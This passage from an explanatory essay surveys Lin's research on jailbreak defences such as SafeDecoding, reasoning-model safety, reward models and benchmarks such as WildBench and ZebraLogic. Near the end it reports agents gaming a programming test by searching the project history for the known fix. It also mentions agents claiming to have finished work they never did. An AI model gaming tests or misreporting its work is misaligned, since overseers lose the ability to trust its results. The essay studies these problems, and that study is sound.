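Lin co-wrote *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a defence against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make an aligned model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The defence relies on how much the opening of an answer matters. The paper reports that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first word, openings such as "Sorry" are still among the model's top candidates.

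Their defence first makes an "expert" copy of the model by fine-tuning it on refusals of 36 harmful requests. When a user then asks something, the software compares the top candidates of both models for the next token and keeps those that appear on both lists. If the original model gives a token x the probability p(x) and the expert gives it p′(x), the new score is

p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x)),

with α set to 3. This strongly favours tokens that the expert finds more likely than the original model does. The software applies the rule to the first two tokens only and then lets the original model continue alone.

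SafeDecoding reduced the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak against Vicuna-7b from between 40% and 100% to at most 9%. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, which was already more resistant, it reduced the highest success rate from 32% to 4%. Ordinary answers got slightly worse. On MT-Bench, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama's from 6.38 to 6.07, and ratings for helpfulness on Lin's just-eval-instruct questions fell by about 5%.

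The success rates somewhat understate how often attacks worked, because Xu and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever the reply contained a stock phrase of refusal. In 31 of 250 replies, or about one in eight, the model first refused and then complied, though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the replies were, which don't depend on stock phrases, also fell steeply with Vicuna.

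The defence supports the view that refusal is a shallow behaviour, since 36 requests and two tokens were enough to restore most of it. This shallowness may also explain why refusal is fragile. ChatBug, another 2024 paper Lin co-wrote with this group, describes a common weakness in aligned models caused by chat templates, so a model's safety depends partly on the format of its input.

### Safety when a model reasons at length

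*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Lin also co-authored, tested 12 reasoning models on two sets of harmful requests, one plain and one made up of jailbreaks. None did well on both. QwQ gave safe replies to 97% of the plain requests but only 64% of the jailbreaks, and the best score on the jailbreaks was 67%.

When the researchers forced the reasoning section to be empty, safety rose sharply. One 7-billion-parameter model went from 36% safe replies to nearly 100% on the plain requests, and from 50% to 89% on the jailbreaks. The model already had a tendency to refuse, which the long reasoning somehow suppressed.

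They then fine-tuned the same model on 40,000 safe replies to make it safer. Training on short replies from GPT-3.5 made it about 95% safe on both sets but lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.3% to 14.5%. Training on safe replies that included long reasoning preserved its LiveCodeBench score but made it only 53% and 61% safe. Both kinds of training raised its score on another programming test, HumanEval. Still, the drop on LiveCodeBench fits poorly with a sharp division between style and ability, because the short replies were safe answers to risky questions and had little to do with programming.

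### Why the best model isn't always the best teacher

If tuning mostly draws out what a model already has, the best teacher for a small model may not be the strongest one. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), again including Lin, tested this in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, using five base models with 1.5 to 4 billion weights. They had twenty aligned models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then fine-tuned each base model on each teacher's answers.

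Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Google's Gemma-2 with 9 billion weights taught almost every student better than the 27-billion version, and Llama-3.1 with 70 billion weights taught better than the 405-billion version. In a separate test with one student, GPT-4 was the worst of the seven teachers, with an average score of 5.7 against 16.2 for the best, Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4's answers were shorter, and the researchers suspect that the judge preferred the longer answers that students learned from the other teachers, which would mean the scores partly measured style.

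Xu and colleagues explain the main result by the *compatibility* of teacher and student, and compare a poor match to giving a primary school child a university textbook. Students generally learned more from teachers in their own model family, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma learned most from its own tuned version. To measure compatibility, they calculate how improbable the teacher's answers are under the student model before any tuning. This measure, combined with a reward model's score for the answers, predicted the best teachers better than almost any other measure they tried.

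This measure is similar to the base rank in Lin's 2023 paper, but here it helps predict how much a student will gain. Small models seem to gain most from answers they were already fairly likely to give.

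## Benchmarks for aligned models: WildBench, RewardBench and ZebraLogic

An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, can prefer a wrong answer that reads well, as GPT-4o did with school mathematics. Lin's next projects tried to make tests of aligned models harder to pass through style alone. WildBench used difficult requests and gave the judge a checklist, while ZebraLogic used puzzles whose answers can be checked without a judge.

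### WildBench

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* because they thought existing tests didn't resemble real use. AlpacaEval included a question about the capital of Australia and more than 20 requests for recipes, while over 57% of Arena-Hard was coding. One user in WildBench asks for a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some ancient Indian history.

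WildBench's requests come from WildChat, AI2's collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The team dropped very short and very long requests, conversations of more than five turns, anything toxic or not in English, and near-duplicates. They kept only the last conversation from each device. Three models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the team discarded those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest in roughly the original mix of subjects, and human reviewers helped cut these to 1,024. WildBench therefore represents only difficult, non-toxic requests in English. WildChat's maintainers agreed to keep the chosen tasks out of their public data so that developers wouldn't train on them by accident.

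Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, goes through the checklist and lists the answer's strengths and weaknesses before giving a verdict. For the G20 essay, it has to check whether the answer exceeds 1,200 words and includes the Indian references.

WildBench scores models in two ways. For *WB-Score*, the judge grades a single answer from 1 to 10. Lin and his co-authors subtract 5 from each grade and double the result, so that a barely acceptable answer counts as zero. For *WB-Reward*, the judge compares the answer with one from a fixed opponent. The tested model gets 1 point if its answer is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. The final score averages the results against three opponents of different strength: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku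 and Llama-2-70B-chat. Using only a strong opponent would make it hard to tell weak models apart, since they would all lose.

### The judge's taste for long answers

LLM judges tend to favour longer answers. To reduce this bias, WildBench changes the result to a tie if the winner is only slightly better and its answer is more than K characters longer.

Suppose two models, X and Y, answer the question about red wine on a cotton shirt. X writes 1,900 characters, Y writes 1,200, and the judge finds X's answer slightly better. If K is 500, X scores 0 instead of 0.5 because its answer is more than 500 characters longer than Y's. If X had written 1,600 characters, the gap would have been only 400, and X would have scored 0.5. If the judge had found X's answer much better, X would have scored 1 regardless of length. If the judge had slightly preferred Y's shorter answer, X would have scored −0.5.

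The rule can't help when a judge's bias toward length is strong enough to turn "slightly better" into "much better". Lin and colleagues argue that WildBench is robust to length anyway, because Llama-2-70B-chat and Llama-3-70B-Instruct write answers of about the same length but rank 33rd and 5th. This shows that length alone doesn't determine rank, but a judge could rank those two models correctly and still favor padded answers.

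It is also hard to say how much credit for length is too much. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues split a win rate into qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and the amount of information in the answer, which does. Some users presumably want more information. WildBench's leaderboard let visitors choose their own K, which is sensible because this is a matter of taste.

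### What agreement with Chatbot Arena proves

To check the judge against people, Lin and his co-authors used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. The table gives the correlation between several automatic measures and Arena's ratings on hard English prompts, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

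| Measure | Top 6 models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward (K = 500) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| WB-Score | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Average length of answers | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The paper stresses the first column, on the grounds that new models will compete with the best ones. But that column covers only six models. A standard 95% interval around Arena-Hard's 0.91 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99, which includes every other figure in the column, even the one for length. Over all 14 models, WB-Reward still comes first, but WB-Score does slightly worse than AlpacaEval.

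The length rule raised WB-Reward's correlation over the 14 models only from 0.973 to 0.976. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports a larger gain from its own adjustment, which raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. In a separate comparison, WildBench's checklists raised WB-Score's correlation slightly, from 0.905 to 0.925.

The more useful evidence for WildBench may be a case where its ranking differed from AlpacaEval's. A version of Llama-3-8B tuned with a method called SimPO scored 44.7% on AlpacaEval, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct, almost nine times its size, scored 34.4%. On WildBench, the larger model scored higher overall, though the smaller one roughly matched it on creative writing and requests for information, which make up much of AlpacaEval. This fits the earlier evidence that a little tuning improves chat faster than it improves harder skills.

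Agreement with Arena is only as valuable as Arena's votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. One company tested 27 versions. The paper also estimates that training on even limited Arena data could raise a model's score on Arena-Hard, whose questions come from the same site, by up to 112% in relative terms. LMArena, which runs the site, estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that private testing adds about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that this gain disappears as new votes come in. This answers the complaint about publishing only the best score fairly well, but not the one about training, because a model that has learned what voters like will continue to please new voters.

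A high correlation mainly shows that WildBench is a quick, cheap substitute for the Arena vote. Running WB-Score took about ten minutes and $5. Lin and his co-authors also chose K = 500 because it gave the highest agreement with Arena, so that choice accounts for a little of the agreement. Voters may also share the judge's weaknesses, since few people will check the arithmetic in an answer before they vote for it.

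### RewardBench

The same worry applies during training, where a reward model stands in for the voter. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models directly. Lambert led the project, and Lin was one of eleven co-authors.

Each test item has a prompt, a *chosen* answer and a *rejected* one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and passes if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of items it passes, so guessing gives 50%. Older test sets recorded annotators' preferences, and because annotators disagree, accuracy on them peaks at 60% to 70%. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs where anyone could verify why the rejected answer was worse, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

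The main categories are:

- Chat, with 358 fairly easy pairs from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench;
- Chat Hard, with 456 pairs that include trick questions and well-written answers to a slightly different question;
- Safety, with 740 pairs that test both refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous;
- Reasoning, with 1,431 pairs of correct and faulty code or mathematics.

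Older preference test sets form a fifth category with half the weight.

RewardBench evaluated more than 80 models. The best one scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9% on Chat but 76.8% on Chat Hard. Many others did far worse on the trick questions. Starling-RM-34B also scored 96.9% on Chat, but only 31.3% on pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model systematically preferred the answer to the wrong question. A developer who used it for RLHF would risk training an assistant to answer the wrong question.

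The Safety results showed three types of model. UltraRM-13b preferred a refusal in only 18% of the dangerous cases but handled 94.8% of the harmless ones correctly. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred a refusal in 93.0% of the dangerous cases but handled only 41.6% of the harmless ones correctly. The best models did well on both.

Many of the tested models weren't built as reward models at all. Developers had tuned them by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains an assistant on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. One can still extract a score for an answer y to a prompt x:

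r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

Here π is the tuned model's probability for the answer, π_ref is the probability under the model it started from, and β is a constant. The score is high if tuning made the answer more likely. This resembles Lin's comparison of base and aligned models, but it uses whole answers instead of single tokens. DPO models did poorly on the older preference sets, and their results varied more than those of ordinary reward models.

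### RewardBench 2 and the link to training

Lambert and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had shown that a good RewardBench score led to a better assistant. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with a successor, *RewardBench 2*, which Lin did not co-author. Its 1,865 prompts are mostly unpublished requests from the WildChat project. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. New categories test factual accuracy and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another new category, Ties, uses prompts with several right answers. If the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, a good reward model should score red and green above any wrong answer without strongly preferring one to the other.

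Models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Part of the drop must come from the format, since random guessing now scores 25% instead of 50%.

The new scores are good predictors of how well a reward model works in *best-of-N sampling*, where an assistant writes several answers and the software keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with 16 answers per prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked.

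Benchmark scores were a weaker guide to how well a reward model worked in training. The researchers used 17 reward models to tune the same starting model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Apart from the weakest, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced assistants of similar quality. Some with top scores produced worse assistants because they came from a different model family than the model being tuned. The paper recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model rather than using the top-scoring reward model directly. The work on teacher and student models had a similar finding, that the strongest teacher was often a poor match for the student.

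Lin also helped build models that judge generated text. PairRM, LLM-Blender's pairwise ranker, was the smallest model RewardBench tested, with 400 million weights. TIGERScore (2023), which Dongfu Jiang led, grades text and explains the grade. Prometheus 2 (2024) is an open judge model. Its larger version scored 75.3 on RewardBench, about the same as Llama-3-70B-Instruct and well below the best reward models. Lin also co-wrote WildVision (2024), which collects votes as Chatbot Arena does, but for models that can also take images as input.

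### ZebraLogic

A reward model that led RewardBench helped little with logic puzzles. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o attempt each of 1,000 puzzles 32 times. A single attempt solved 31.7% of them. Using the reward model to choose among the attempts raised this to 33.9%, while a simple majority vote raised it to 38.0%. At least one attempt was right for 60.3% of the puzzles, so the reward model missed most of the available gain.

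The puzzles are of the kind known as Einstein's riddle. In one small example, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses in a row. Each has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
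5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), so he can't be in the first house, and clue 6 rules out the second. Eric is therefore in the third house and the cook in the second. The photographer must then be in the third house and the gardener in the first. Arnold, who drinks water, must be in the second house, which leaves Peter in the first with tea.

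A computer makes each ZebraLogic puzzle by filling in a grid at random, writing down every clue that is true of it, and removing clues as long as the puzzle still has only one solution. The answer is known in advance, and new puzzles take almost no effort to make. A model gets credit only if every cell is right.

Lin and his co-authors measured difficulty in two ways. The first is the number of possible grids, which is (N!)^M for N houses and M attributes. This is 216 for the example above and about 10¹⁷ for the largest puzzles, which have six houses and six attributes. The second is the number of times Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack. The two measures can differ, since a large puzzle may still be solvable by a series of simple deductions.

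Accuracy fell steeply as the number of possible grids grew:

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

The paper calls this the "curse of complexity". It is partly due to the all-or-nothing scoring. A model that got each cell right 95% of the time, independently, would solve 81% of puzzles with four cells and only 16% of those with 36. But GPT-4o filled in only half of all cells correctly, so its errors were more than occasional slips.

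On ZebraLogic, larger models did better on small puzzles but hardly any better on big ones. Longer reasoning helped much more. An early version of o1 wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o wrote. It used about 400 tokens for each contradiction the Z3 solver ran into, but past a certain difficulty its reasoning stopped getting longer. Asking GPT-4o to check its own answer raised its score by about one point.

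The ZebraLogic abstract suggests "inherent constraints" in how models reason. The table is weak evidence for that, because training models to reason had already raised accuracy on the largest puzzles from almost zero to 42.5%. The scores also date from early 2025, so they don't show the limits of current models. Newer scores aren't available from Lin's leaderboard, because its Hugging Face page, WildEval, shows a runtime error instead of the rankings. A current model that can run code could probably also pass such a puzzle to a solver like Z3, which would test something different.

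*Faith and Fate* (2023), which Nouha Dziri led and Lin co-wrote, was a forerunner of ZebraLogic. It used grid puzzles to study compositionality, the ability to combine simple steps into a longer solution. ZebraLogic made the difficulty easier to control and also tested the new reasoning models.

Small differences in procedure can affect scores on tests like these more than differences between models do. Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that a mismatch in format alone can lower a score from 60% to nearly zero. Lin (2024) released ZeroEval, a free tool that standardises the procedure by using one set of scripts to run ZebraLogic and four other tests, which cover knowledge, mathematics and code.

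### Lin's views on evaluation

There are few traceable public comments by Lin on leaderboards, LLM judges or open models, so his papers are the best guide to his views. *WildBench* criticises Chatbot Arena as expensive, slow and not open enough about its data, and notes that the site doesn't give every model the same questions. The paper still treats Chatbot Arena's ratings as the standard to match.

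Lin and his co-authors are fairly comfortable with LLM judges. They tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large, got nearly the same ranking from each, and recommend using only one to save money. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the three judges could agree because they share a bias, such as a bias toward long answers. Lin and his co-authors also want judges to write out their reasons so that people can check them.

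*WildBench* reports that the open models Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B were weaker than the leading closed models at coding and mathematics, a gap similar to the one reported in the URIAL paper. Lin's work on puzzles shows his interest in closing that gap through training. In an early write-up of *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and Choi (2024) wondered whether fine-tuning on artificial logic puzzles could improve a model's general abilities. The 2025 paper says that models need explicit training in step-by-step reasoning, for example by reinforcement learning, which suggests that Lin does not consider all tuning superficial.

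### From single answers to long tasks

By 2026 developers were mostly comparing their best models on longer tasks. Lambert describes how tests have followed training goals, from chat to mathematics and code and now to whole professional tasks, and how each generation of tests stops distinguishing between models once scores near the maximum. When Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models in the same week of February 2026, the differences on the main benchmarks were tiny, and people found out which model they preferred by using both.

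In these newer tests, a model works as an agent, with files, tools and hours to finish a task. A program called a *harness* manages its prompts and tools, and can affect the score more than the choice of model does. In one environment of ARC-AGI-3, a recent reasoning test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one made by hand. A thorough run of such tests can cost over $100,000, compared with $5 for WB-Score. Agents also find shortcuts. In 24% of its attempts at one set of programming tasks, an open model searched the project's history for the fix that human programmers had later made.

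Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, earns money from an industry whose products it ranks. Its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, it added a ranking for alignment, IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The ranking covers whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source, or claims to have finished work that it hasn't. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. It is much harder for a voter to notice that an agent never ran the tests it reported as passed than to judge an essay, which the voter can read in full before choosing.
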